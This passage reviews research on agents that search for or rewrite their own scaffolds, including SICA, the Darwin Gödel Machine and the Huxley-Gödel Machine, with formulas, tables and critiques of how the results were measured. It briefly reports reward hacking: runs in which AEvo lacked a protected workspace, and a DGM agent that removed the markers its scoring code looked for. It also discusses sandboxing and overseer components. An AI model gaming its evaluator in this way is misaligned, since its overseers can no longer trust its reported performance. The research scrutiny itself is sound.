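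The results in other areas are less striking. A scaffold that retrieves solved problems raised scores on olympiad-level maths by an average of 4.7 points across five models, but plain keyword retrieval raised them by 3.4. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.6, Meta-Harness reached 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the hand-built scaffolds it started from. That is a difference of less than two tasks out of 89. Lee and colleagues also used the same tasks to search for the scaffold and to score it, so the 76.4% is a development score.

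In one logged Terminal-Bench search, the improver's first two candidates each fixed a different bug but scored worse than the original. Both also contained a new instruction to clean up, and the improver inferred that this was making the agent delete things it still needed. Removing the instruction while keeping the fixes recovered most of the lost score. After three more failures, the improver left the control loop unchanged and added one command that collects information about the working environment before the first model call, which produced the best version so far.

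*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the improver much less freedom. The model that does the tasks also proposes the changes. It receives failures grouped by apparent cause, examples of behaviour to preserve, and a list of earlier edits. It may edit only declared points in one configuration file, such as the instructions for checking work or the limit on tool calls, and each edit must be small and address one kind of failure.

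The system divides the tasks into a practice set, which supplies the failures, and a check set, which the improver never sees. If Δ is the change in the number of tasks passed, it accepts an edit when

Δ_practice ≥ 0, Δ_check ≥ 0, and at least one of them is above 0.

It then merges all the accepted edits from the round. Two edits that each help on their own could still conflict, and the system doesn't score the combination until the start of the next round.

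Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested three open models on three benchmarks, and scores rose in all nine combinations. GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B went from 18.0% to 36.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The edits were often simple. For example, MiniMax M2.5 did better when told to create a first version of the required output file early, and to change course after 50 tool messages.

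The paper also reports gains on the check set in all nine cases, but these are less impressive because the check set is not held-out data. The method uses it to choose which edits to keep, and rejects any edit that lowers the score. In one case the gain was a single extra success in 66 attempts. The starting scaffold was also deliberately minimal, which left plenty of easy improvements.

### Editing the search procedure

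AEvo instead has an agent revise the search procedure itself. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*, start with a simple procedure that takes the best candidate, has a model rewrite it, and scores the result. A coding agent, called the meta agent, then reads the accumulated candidates, scores, logs, failures and costs. It can edit the procedure's code, including how the procedure picks parents, what feedback it passes on and how it uses its budget. The meta agent also decides how many rounds to run before the next edit, but it can't edit the evaluator or the official scores. An edited procedure doesn't have to pass a test before use, and the meta agent revises it again if the results are poor.

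On one task from ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC, the meta agent first had the procedure generate several answers and score them locally. It then fixed a fault that had blocked feedback. When progress stalled, it dropped old feedback and asked for more varied attempts. This produced a stronger candidate, but the agent's next two edits made things worse.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues compared AEvo with earlier methods, using Gemini 3 Flash to do the tasks. Each figure averages three runs of up to 20 rounds.

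| Method | Terminal-Bench | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no search | 28.6 | 21.8 |
| GEPA | 41.4 | 22.5 |
| ADAS | 38.6 | 36.0 |
| AFlow | 44.3 | 31.8 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 44.3 | 29.8 |
| AEvo | 53.8 | 47.0 |

AEvo leads by a large margin, but its search cost about three times as much as the others, so the comparison was not made at equal budgets. The table also gives a fairer picture of ADAS, which beat AFlow on ARC-AGI-2 but lost to it on Terminal-Bench.

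### Building tools during the task

All these searches happen before the agent starts its real work. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has the task agent improve itself while it works. It starts from mini-swe-agent, which has only the command line, and adds an instruction that the agent can write its own tools as small scripts. After every step, the model is reminded to consider whether a new tool would help. The agent uses information from only the current task. It can write any script, and no evaluator has to approve a tool before the agent uses it.

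Many of the tools are simple. A standard text-replacement command reports success even when it finds no match, so an agent may treat an unchanged file as fixed. One of the agent's own editing tools prints a warning in that case. Other tools are specialized, such as a script that displays library records in an unusual file format.

On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 70.6% to 75.4%, and the average cost per task rose from $0.56 to $0.68. Gemini 3 Pro went from 74.2% to 77.4%, a leading result in November 2025, though GPT 5.5 has since done better in plain mini-swe-agent. The reminders seem important. On a sample of 50 tasks, Sonnet solved 62% without tool-making, 64% with only the initial instructions, and 76% with the reminders as well. The full benchmark shows a much smaller gain, so the sample probably exaggerates the effect.

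Weak models can do much worse with this freedom. GPT-5 Nano fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 tasks because it didn't understand the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in loops.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools when the task ends, so its self-modification doesn't last. It avoids the cost of a search but adds a little to the cost of every task. With Sonnet, the extra $0.12 per task would add up to the price of a $300 ADAS search after 2,500 tasks. Live-SWE-agent makes most sense when tasks differ so much that a tool built for one would rarely help with another. Rebuilding the same editor for each task in a long series of similar ones would be wasteful.

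### Narrow operators or free code

A narrow set of operators makes each trial more likely to run and easier to interpret. If accuracy falls after AFlow adds one review step, that step is probably the cause. When a Meta-Harness candidate changed both a prompt and the control logic, the improver needed another trial to separate the effects. Operators also make the improver's task easier, because it only has to combine parts that already work.

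Someone has to choose these operators in advance, which limits them. AFlow's operators suit questions with checkable answers, and none would collect information about a computer before starting work. They may also matter less than they seem to, since AFlow still scored 93.1% on the grade-school maths problems without its ready-made operators, compared with 93.5% in the main test, and built its own version of the ensemble. On this easy benchmark, the operators mostly made the search faster.

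Free code editing should gain more as models improve. Lee and colleagues think their approach only became practical around early 2026, when coding agents got much better. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve a scaffold when they aren't given a search strategy, found that newer models generally do better. For a strong coding model with enough test tasks, free code editing now looks like the better choice. Operators still make sense when the improver is weak or each test is expensive.

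Some systems fall in between. *HarnessX* (2026) lets new code run at fixed points in the control loop and lists what it may change at each one. For example, code that runs just before a tool call can alter the tool's input, while code at the end of a step can only read. *HERA* (2026), a system for agents that need to know when to abstain, allows much broader edits to prompts, memory, tools and control logic, but not to the tasks, scoring rules or budgets. Even a search with few other limits needs that restriction. When Zhang, Gu and colleagues removed AEvo's protected workspace on a task about speeding up code, two of three runs ended in reward hacking.

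## Having a coding agent rewrite its own code

Most of the searches described so far use a separate program to rewrite the agent. Two systems from spring 2025, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and the Darwin Gödel Machine, instead had a coding agent edit its own codebase, in the hope that each improvement would help the agent make the next one.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, an agent that edits its own code instead of relying on a separate improver. In each round, SICA runs its newest version on a set of benchmarks and stores the results in an archive. The best version so far then reads the archive, decides on an improvement and implements it in its own code to produce the next version. SICA may edit its entire codebase, while the improver in ADAS writes only one function.

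The first version of the agent could open and close files, overwrite a file and run shell commands. It could also hand parts of a job to sub-agents, each with its own conversation, which keeps the main conversation short. An overseer (a separate model call that runs every 30 seconds) checks whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task, and can send it a message or stop it. The agent is allowed to edit all of these parts, including the overseer.

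SICA decides which version is best by a utility score that also counts speed and cost:

U = 0.5·p + 0.25·(1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25·(1 − min(1, time/300 s))

Here p is the benchmark score, from 0 to 1. SICA stops any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves its utility. A correct fix that takes 150 seconds and costs $2 has a utility of 0.825. A wrong answer that takes 30 seconds and costs $1 still gets 0.45, more than the 0.35 for an attempt that has written the correct fix for $2 but is still running at 300 seconds. A change that only makes the agent faster can therefore raise its utility.

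Robeyns and colleagues used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from LiveCodeBench, which resembles competitive programming. They added two benchmarks of their own, one for editing files and one for finding where a codebase defines a name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran most of the agent, and o3-mini handled difficult reasoning. The run had 15 rounds and cost about $7,000.

The SWE-bench score rose from 17% to 53%, but not steadily. It reached 38% in round 4, fell to 27% in round 8, and rose to 47% in round 9. It was back at 27% in round 13, then reached 53% in round 14 and 51% in round 15. A score near 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so many of the smaller changes are probably noise, but the overall rise is too large to be luck. The 53% is also the highest of 16 scores, which biases it slightly upward. LiveCodeBench improved much less, from 65% to 71% by the last round.

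Much of the early gain came from editing files faster. The agent soon switched from overwriting whole files to using tools that change only part of a file, and in round 9 it built a tool that finds definitions by parsing the code. Robeyns and colleagues point out that their five-minute limit probably lowered the starting agent's score. With more time per task, it might have scored well above 17%, and the gain would have been smaller.

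In a second experiment, on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, SICA made little improvement. The o3-mini model alone scored 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks, while the whole agent averaged 76%. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, and some of the reasoning steps it added may have hindered the model.

SICA's main weakness is that it builds only on its best version so far. If a change lowers the score at first but would make a later change much more useful, SICA records the weaker version in the archive, where the improver can read about it, but never uses it as a parent. A mediocre version that gets one lucky score also remains the parent until another version beats that score. Robeyns and colleagues also found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones. A run that began with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, tended to produce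 variations on it.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (DGM; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent build on any earlier version that still works. The system starts with one agent and generates 80 more, one per iteration. In each iteration, it picks a parent from the archive of working versions, finds something to improve, has the parent edit a copy of its own code, and tests the result.

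The starting agent has two tools. One runs commands in Bash, a standard command line. The other can only view, create or overwrite whole files, like version 0 in the invented example at the start. The agent's prompt gives the location of the code, the problem to solve and how to run the project's tests. Zhang and colleagues kept this agent simple so that improvements would be easy to see, which also left room for changes that human designers had already made to other agents.

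To choose a parent, the DGM looks at each agent's score αᵢ and its number of children nᵢ, counting only children that can still edit code:

sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5)))

hᵢ = 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

pᵢ = sᵢhᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼhⱼ

The first term, s, favours high scores and rises most steeply around 50%. The second, h, favours agents that have few children. Multiplying them gives each agent's weight, and dividing by the total gives its probability p of becoming the next parent. An agent with a perfect score can't be a parent, since it has nothing left to improve on the benchmark. With three agents in the archive, the calculation might look like this:

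| | Score | Working children | s | h | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20% | 2 | 0.047 | 0.333 | 0.016 | 4% |
| Agent B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 70% |
| Agent C | 50% | 4 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 26% |

The DGM usually picks B, which scores only 10 points lower than C and has no children yet. A system that always builds on the best version would pick C. If C had no children either, the DGM would pick it with 64% probability. A's chance is small but never zero. Broken children don't count, so producing them doesn't lower an agent's weight.

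OpenAI's o1 model, rather than the parent, chooses what to improve. It uses the parent's code, the log of a failed task, the patch (the set of code changes) the parent proposed, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. Its prompt calls for one general improvement, not a fix for that task. o1 writes the proposal as a feature request, which the parent carries out like any other programming job. Showing o1 the hidden tests could let answers leak into the agent's code, but Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

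Some of the requests don't come from a failed task. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, reanalysed the released logs and found three goals that the designers had written for SWE-bench: avoiding empty patches, dealing with randomness in the agent's results, and coping with the model's limit on input length. A parent that qualifies for all three receives one of them 58% of the time and a randomly chosen failed task 42% of the time. The designers therefore set some of the direction of the agent's changes, in addition to building the self-modification loop.

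The parent then edits the copy, and the new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140. On Polyglot, an agent must solve more than 40% of the first 10 tasks to continue, and testing stops at 60.

Testing in stages avoids long evaluations of poor agents, but it leaves many scores imprecise. For an agent that solves about half its tasks, the standard error is about 6 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200. The SWE-bench tasks also come from only three projects. The first 60 are from the web framework Django and the documentation generator Sphinx, and the other 140 are from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. Django supplies about three-quarters of the full set, so a change that suits Django could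 raise an agent's score more than it improves the agent's coding in general.

The Darwin Gödel Machine adds a new agent to its archive if the agent runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't outperform its parent. It discards the others because they could neither solve tasks nor modify themselves.

### Results and cost

After 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent's score on 200 SWE-bench tasks had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. The search had brought a very basic agent up to about the level of OpenHands, a good open-source agent designed by people, which scored 51.0% on the same tasks with the same model.

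On Polyglot, where o3-mini solved the exercises, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search. When Zhang and colleagues ran the full benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best agent scored 30.7%. The best agent's score commonly drops like this when a search selects it on a small set of tasks, because some of its original score is luck. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks used in the search, so it may be somewhat too high, although the larger task set should limit the problem. Some of the gains carried over to other models and from one benchmark to the other.

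GPT 5.5 now scores far higher than this in the very plain mini-swe-agent, without any self-modification. Newer self-modifying agents also start from stronger models. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) raised the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the same system reached 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. Because the underlying models have changed, we can't tell from these scores how much the method has improved.

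The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, roughly three times the cost of the SICA run. Much of that probably went on testing. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and about 41 of the 80 new agents worked, so testing each working agent on the first 60 tasks would have cost about $14,000. Running an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost only about $5.

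### The changes it made to itself

Six code changes lead from the starting agent to the best one on SWE-bench. The first makes the agent start again if its finished patch is empty or changes only test files. The second lets the agent view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file.

The third change replaces whole-file overwriting with string replacement. The model supplies the old text and the new text, and the tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file. This prevents edits in the wrong place. The fourth change summarises older messages when a conversation exceeds the model's input limit, so the agent can carry on.

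With the fifth change, the agent writes up to three candidate patches, runs the project's existing tests on each, and has a model pick the best. With the sixth and last, it uses the earlier patches and their test results when writing each new one, and it asks the model to choose only when the top candidates have equal test scores.

These changes would not surprise a software engineer, and some were less original than they sound. The published code changes show that the starting agent already imported a function for breaking ties between candidate patches. The agent built a working procedure around it. Part of the gain also required more computation, because the new procedure makes several attempts per task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents cost more to run, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. A fairer baseline would give the starting agent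 three attempts as well.

The best Polyglot agent ended up with similar features, including string replacement and retries informed by test results. It also gained an undo command and one for inserting text at a given line. A later change to its code left the insert command unable to add text above a file's first line. The fault remained, perhaps because the agent could make the same edit in other ways and so lost little on the benchmark.

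Small design differences can matter a lot. Agents 6 and 24 in the SWE-bench run both came from attempts to allow finer edits. Agent 6 kept the old edit command and added options for the type of edit and a list of actions, while agent 24 swapped the old command for string replacement. Agent 6 scored 23.3% and agent 24 scored 40.5%, and many later agents descend from agent 24. A tool with fewer options is probably easier for a model to call correctly, though other differences between the two agents may have contributed to the gap. An archive lets the search retry an idea in a different form after a bad first attempt.

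### What happened when parts were removed

Zhang and colleagues tested three reduced versions of the system. The first has a fixed improver, so the starting agent makes every edit. The second is greedy and follows SICA's rule of always building on the best agent so far. The third has no archive and always builds on the newest agent that works.

| Version | Who edits which agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
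|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Any archived agent edits itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best agent so far edits itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed improver | The starting agent edits any archived agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | The newest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The full system wins by a wide margin, but the released logs contain only one run each of the full system, the fixed improver and the version without an archive on each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues did run the full DGM three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the Polyglot results, unless the reduced versions vary much more between runs. There are no repeat runs to support the same conclusion for SWE-bench.

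The budgets weren't equal either. Each version ran for 80 iterations, but the full system cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the runs with a fixed improver and without an archive cost about $10,000 each. Some of the difference arose because working agents get more tests and better agents tend to make more model calls. Still, the experiment doesn't show what the cheaper versions would have achieved with another $12,000 each.

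Rong He found little evidence in the logs that the fixed improver scored lower because the other agents got better at improving themselves. In the full SWE-bench run, better parents did not make edits that raised the score by more, but they did produce working agents more often. When agents edited themselves, 49% of attempts produced a working agent, and the share rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. With the fixed improver, the share was 33%, and it fell from 42% to 23%. On Polyglot the gap was larger, at 75% against 23%.

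The starting agent apparently had more and more trouble editing code as that code became less like its own. Self-modification avoided this and gave the search more candidates to choose from, which is a more limited advantage than steadily better ideas. If 43% of an agent's children work at the start, that share can grow by a factor of at most about 2.3.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) argues that comparing an evolving improver with a frozen one can't by itself establish that the improver got better. It calls for a swap test, in which an earlier and a later improver start from the same agent with the same budget. In the DGM comparison, the two improvers were soon editing different agents, so the experiment can't separate the improver's skill from the state of the code it was editing.

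### The case for an archive

The very low score without an archive is weaker evidence for the archive's value than it appears, because that version also lacks selection. It replaces its current agent with any new one that works, even if the new one scores worse. The result shows that edits made without selection produce almost no improvement. In that run, the average edit changed the SWE-bench score by only 0.1 points.

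The greedy version is a better test of the archive because it does select for high scores. It finished 10.3 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points behind on Polyglot. This is decent evidence that the archive helps, though an average over several runs would be much more convincing.

The history of the best SWE-bench agent supports the same conclusion. Two of its ancestors, created at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A greedy search would have abandoned both, but the DGM built on them and eventually produced an agent that beat all earlier ones. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, argues in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such weaker ancestors were instrumental in finding useful new features.

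Some changes may be stepping stones, which lower an agent's score at first but lead to better agents later. The dips may also be partly noise, since a good agent can easily score a few points too low on 60 tasks. An archive helps in both cases, because one bad score doesn't end an agent's line. But two dips in the winning line don't show how often building on a weaker agent leads to a better one, since many other weak agents may have produced nothing better.

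Selection may explain most of the improvement. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit in the SWE-bench run fixed about 7 and broke about 6. The average gain was 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Rong He simulated a DGM whose edits had no effect on average but varied by a realistic amount, using the real rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. The best simulated agent reached a median of 51%, compared with 50% in the actual run.

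The simulation's settings come from the same runs it is meant to explain, so it can't prove that the real system worked this way. It does show that keeping and building on good accidents would be enough to explain the results. In 90% of simulated runs, the best score fell between 37% and 65%, so luck could make a large difference. That range includes the actual results of the greedy and fixed-improver versions, so a single run of each version isn't enough to tell which is better on SWE-bench.

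### Is a better programmer a better self-improver?

The DGM assumes that an agent with higher coding scores is also better at modifying itself. This is a reasonable assumption because a self-modification, like a SWE-bench task, starts with a written request and ends with a change to a repository. If it holds, the benchmark score measures progress on both skills, and the system needs no separate test of self-improvement.

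However, improving an agent also requires deciding what to change. In the DGM, o1 makes this decision, so neither the benchmark nor the loop tests whether the evolving agent could. SICA leaves the choice to the agent, but Robeyns and colleagues found it difficult to get ideas that were both new and feasible. The assumption is weaker still in the Polyglot experiment, because o3-mini solves the exercises while Claude 3.5 Sonnet makes the self-modifications. A scaffold that suits o3-mini on short exercises may not help Claude edit a larger codebase.

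In the logs, agents that edited themselves became more reliable at producing code that runs. Despite this better programming skill, the average gain per edit fell by 2.1 points for every ten generations, perhaps because the easy improvements came first.

The diagnosis step may be part of the problem. Across the six released runs, Rong He found 145 edits that targeted a failed task and could be checked for whether they fixed it. Only 12 did, compared with 16.4 expected if the choice of target made no difference. The comparison would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points or more. The diagnosis could still have been useful in a general way, because this comparison wouldn't detect the benefit of an edit that helped equally with every task.

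One possible reason is that the parent sees only o1's request, never the failed run, and o1 is told to keep the request general. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures in two projects all led to the same proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines. This was good advice for almost any task, and one failure would have been enough to prompt it. Liu and colleagues think a single failure gives the improver too little information. Their system also compares one agent's runs on several tasks, or two agents' runs on the same task, to tell recurring weaknesses from chance failures.

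### What the agent could not change

The DGM agent can rewrite its prompts, its tools and the code that decides how it approaches a task. It cannot change the benchmark tests, the model's weights, or the rules for choosing parents and admitting agents to the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept those rules fixed to save computation. Evaluating a new rule for choosing parents could take a whole run, while evaluating a new editing tool takes only a few dozen tasks.

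The step that turns failures into requests is also fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026), which describes a successor to the DGM, criticises this step for being handcrafted for coding benchmarks and therefore limiting self-improvement in other fields. The o1 prompt contains a good deal of human advice, such as to make tools work for any repository and not to force the agent to use a particular tool.

Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach also helps guard against reward hacking. In a side experiment on made-up tool calls, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring code looked for.

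Running model-written code is also risky. The instructions published with the *Darwin Gödel Machine* code warn that such code could behave destructively even without malicious intent. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on running time and web access. The archive records the parent and code changes of every agent it keeps, so a person can trace where a harmful change came from and restore a version from before it.

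## Choosing which version to build on next

A search that keeps an archive has to choose a parent for every new version. SICA always picks the agent with the highest score, while the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) favours agents with high scores and few children. Both rules use an agent's score to predict how good its descendants will be, and this prediction can be wrong. One version may score well because of special-case code that makes it harder to edit, while a lower-scoring version may have a sound editing tool that later versions can build on.

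The system can find out whether a version is good to build on only by making new versions from it and testing them, and most of the cost is in the testing. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, put the cost of writing a new version at $0.12 and of testing it on 50 Polyglot exercises at $6.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, tested whether the highest-scoring agent is the best one to build on. They took four groups of four finished agents, had each agent produce three children by the same procedure, and measured how much the children improved on their parent. The top scorer's children did not have the largest average improvement in any group. The selection rules of three existing systems picked the parent whose children improved most 56% to 60% of the time on Terminal-Bench, but only 9% to 18% of the time on banking tasks,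 where a random choice would succeed 25% of the time.

The groups were small, and the measure is biased against high-scoring agents, which have less room to improve. A parent at 70% whose children reach 71% is more useful than one at 50% whose children reach 60%. The result is good evidence that a score doesn't measure an agent's potential to improve, but it isn't a reason to avoid building on the best agents.

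### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, propose judging an agent by how its descendants perform. They call an agent's capacity to lead to better agents its metaproductivity. A clade, a term they take from the biologist Julian Huxley, is an agent together with all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of agent a is

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over every a′ in the final clade of a

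Here U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E is the average over the ways the rest of the search might go. CMP is therefore the expected score of the best agent that this branch of the tree will contain when the budget runs out. A broader measure, global metaproductivity, also counts the effect on the rest of the tree, but it is harder to estimate.

Nobody can calculate CMP directly, because it depends on agents that don't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it from the tests so far:

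estimate(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose a starting agent has two children, A and B, each of which has two children of its own. Every agent has taken 20 tests.

| Agent | Own passes | Clade passes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 of 20 | 65 of 140 | 46% |
| A | 13 of 20 | 26 of 60 | 43% |
| A1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| A2 | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 30% |
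| B | 8 of 20 | 31 of 60 | 52% |
| B1 | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| B2 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 55% |

A has the best score, 65%, so SICA would build on it again. But both of A's children scored far worse than A, while both of B's children scored better than B. HGM therefore lowers its estimate for A to 43%, and B1 becomes the most likely parent. The DGM would also be less likely to choose A because A already has two children, regardless of how well they scored.

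HGM can detect this only after it has created and tested A's children. Before they existed, its estimate for A was A's own score of 65%, so HGM would probably have picked A too.

### Separating new versions from tests

SICA and the DGM test each new agent on a batch of tasks as soon as they create it. HGM treats creating an agent and running a test as separate actions, and chooses between them at each step. If N is the number of tests so far, it creates a new agent when

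N^0.6 ≥ the number of agents in the tree

and otherwise runs one more test. The rule allows about 24 agents after 200 tests and 55 after 800, so the average number of tests per agent rises from about 8 to about 15.

To choose a parent, HGM draws a random number for each agent from a Beta distribution and picks the agent with the highest draw:

θ(a) ~ Beta(τ(1 + clade passes), τ(1 + clade failures))

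This method is called Thompson sampling. The draws centre near the clade's pass rate and vary less as tests accumulate, so a little-tested branch is still chosen occasionally. Early in a search, A's draw in the example would beat B1's only about one time in ten. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It rises from 1 at the start to 2 at the halfway point and 10 when a tenth is left, which makes the choices less random towards the end.

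HGM chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses the agent's own results instead of its clade's. An agent that fails its first few tasks gets few more tests, whereas the DGM would give it at least ten. Strong agents get more tests, which moves the clade's average towards the scores of its best members and so closer to the maximum in the definition of CMP.

When agents are tested one task at a time, they face different random tasks, and Fu and colleagues point out that an agent can score well just by getting easy ones. Running many tests in parallel makes this worse, because easy tasks tend to finish first. Wang, Piękos and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tests before their scores dropped quickly, though the effect had almost disappeared after 50 tests.

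### The link to the Gödel machine

The original Gödel machine adopts a rewrite only when it can prove that the rewrite will be beneficial in the long run. Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions. They assume that only the final agent's performance counts, and that an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when the test takes place or what happened before. They also assume that each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known budget, and that finding proofs uses none of it.

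In this simplified setting, the machine compares a parent with its child, keeps one, and can never return to the other. The final agent must come from the clade of the agent it keeps, so an agent's CMP is the expected final result of keeping that agent. The best possible decision is therefore to keep the one with the higher CMP.

The theorem explains why CMP is a sensible target, but it doesn't guarantee anything about HGM. It assumes we can already predict how well agents that don't exist yet will perform, which is the hard part. It also doesn't show how close the average of past tests comes to the true CMP.

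### How well the estimate works

To test the estimate, Wang, Piękos and colleagues compared it with the best score among an agent's descendants by the end of the search. They calculated the estimate without the agent's own tests or the whole branch containing that best descendant, so that it couldn't include the score it was meant to predict. For SICA and the DGM, they used the agent's own score as the prediction. In the weighted correlations, predictions based on more tests count for more.

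| Correlation | HGM | DGM | SICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.778 | 0.285 | 0.444 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.512 | 0.406 | 0.444 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.626 | 0.383 | 0.274 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.873 | 0.357 | 0.274 |

HGM's estimate is better in every row, but its unweighted lead over SICA on SWE-bench is small. Each method's figures also come from the family tree its own search built, which is why SICA and the DGM get different correlations from the same kind of prediction. Applying both predictions to one tree would be a cleaner test. The current test also covers only agents with at least two branches below them, so it gives no evidence about agents with no children, which make up much of any tree.

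The second comparison gave each method up to 800 tests, with the same starting agent and models. The SWE-bench Verified scores cover 60 tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

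On SWE-bench Verified, SICA stopped making progress after 360 tests because it kept exceeding the model's input limit. HGM solved two more tasks out of 60 than the DGM, which used 2.38 times as many CPU-hours. Two tasks are too few to establish that HGM chooses better parents. The saving in CPU-hours is much more convincing, but most of it probably comes from running new versions and tests in parallel, since the DGM had the same number of tests. A system with a different rule for choosing parents could do the same.

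A later comparison by Ren and colleagues, several of whom also developed HGM, supports the same conclusion. Over three runs of each method on SWE-bench Pro, HGM's average lead over the DGM was no larger than the usual variation between runs, but HGM took 15.7 hours and the DGM took 43.2.

HGM's rule also can't distinguish between new versions before their first tests. With no passes or failures, the draw is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, whatever the code looks like. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* scores a proposed edit before running it, using the parent's pass rate and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. A simple formula, fitted to 96 trial edits, turns these into a prediction. Over twelve runs with GPT-4o on short Python problems, this method reached 87.0% on held-out tasks, against 85.1% for HGM's way of choosing parents. The 95% interval for the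 difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points, so there may be no benefit.

### Learning from comparisons between versions

Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine chooses parents the same way HGM does. Its improver can study a single failure, one agent's runs on two tasks, or runs on the same task by agents from two lineages. If one agent solved the task and the other failed, the improver looks for what the successful agent did differently and adapts it to the other agent's code. The system also tests agents more often on tasks that some agent has already failed, which allows more comparisons without increasing the total number of tests.

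Comparing failures can narrow down their cause. If a task relies on five parts of the scaffold and one is broken, a random guess at which one has a 20% chance of being right. If the same fault also causes a failure on a second task that shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to 50%. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simplified model. The result depends on the failures having a common cause, and in their simulations the advantage disappears when comparisons don't improve the diagnosis.

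In the experiments, HGM and the Mendel Gödel Machine both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 200 tests and 24 new versions. Both started at 68.3% on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. HGM reached 73.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where both started at 50.8%, HGM reached 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.2%.

The Polyglot score fell to 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and to 74.6% without comparisons across lineages. HGM scored higher than 74.6% with neither kind of comparison, so differences of a few points between runs probably mean little. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs. The 15-point lead on Polyglot is still promising, and the comparisons added almost no time to the search.

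### Searching without a reward signal

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) always uses the newest version as the next parent. The agent sees no benchmark tasks or scores during the search. Instead, it learns from records of earlier editing sessions, which contain the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results and the code changes. Because editing an agent is a programming task, problems during an edit can reveal weaknesses that would also hurt the agent on other tasks.

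Two lineages run side by side for ten generations. One is instructed to add missing capabilities, and the other to get better at changing plans when something fails. Each lineage reads both lineages' records from the previous generation. In one run, the second lineage shortened long search results by cutting out the middle of each line, which sometimes hid the matching text. The first lineage found the problem in the record and centred each excerpt on the match. A generation later, the second lineage reproduced the fault and adopted the fix.

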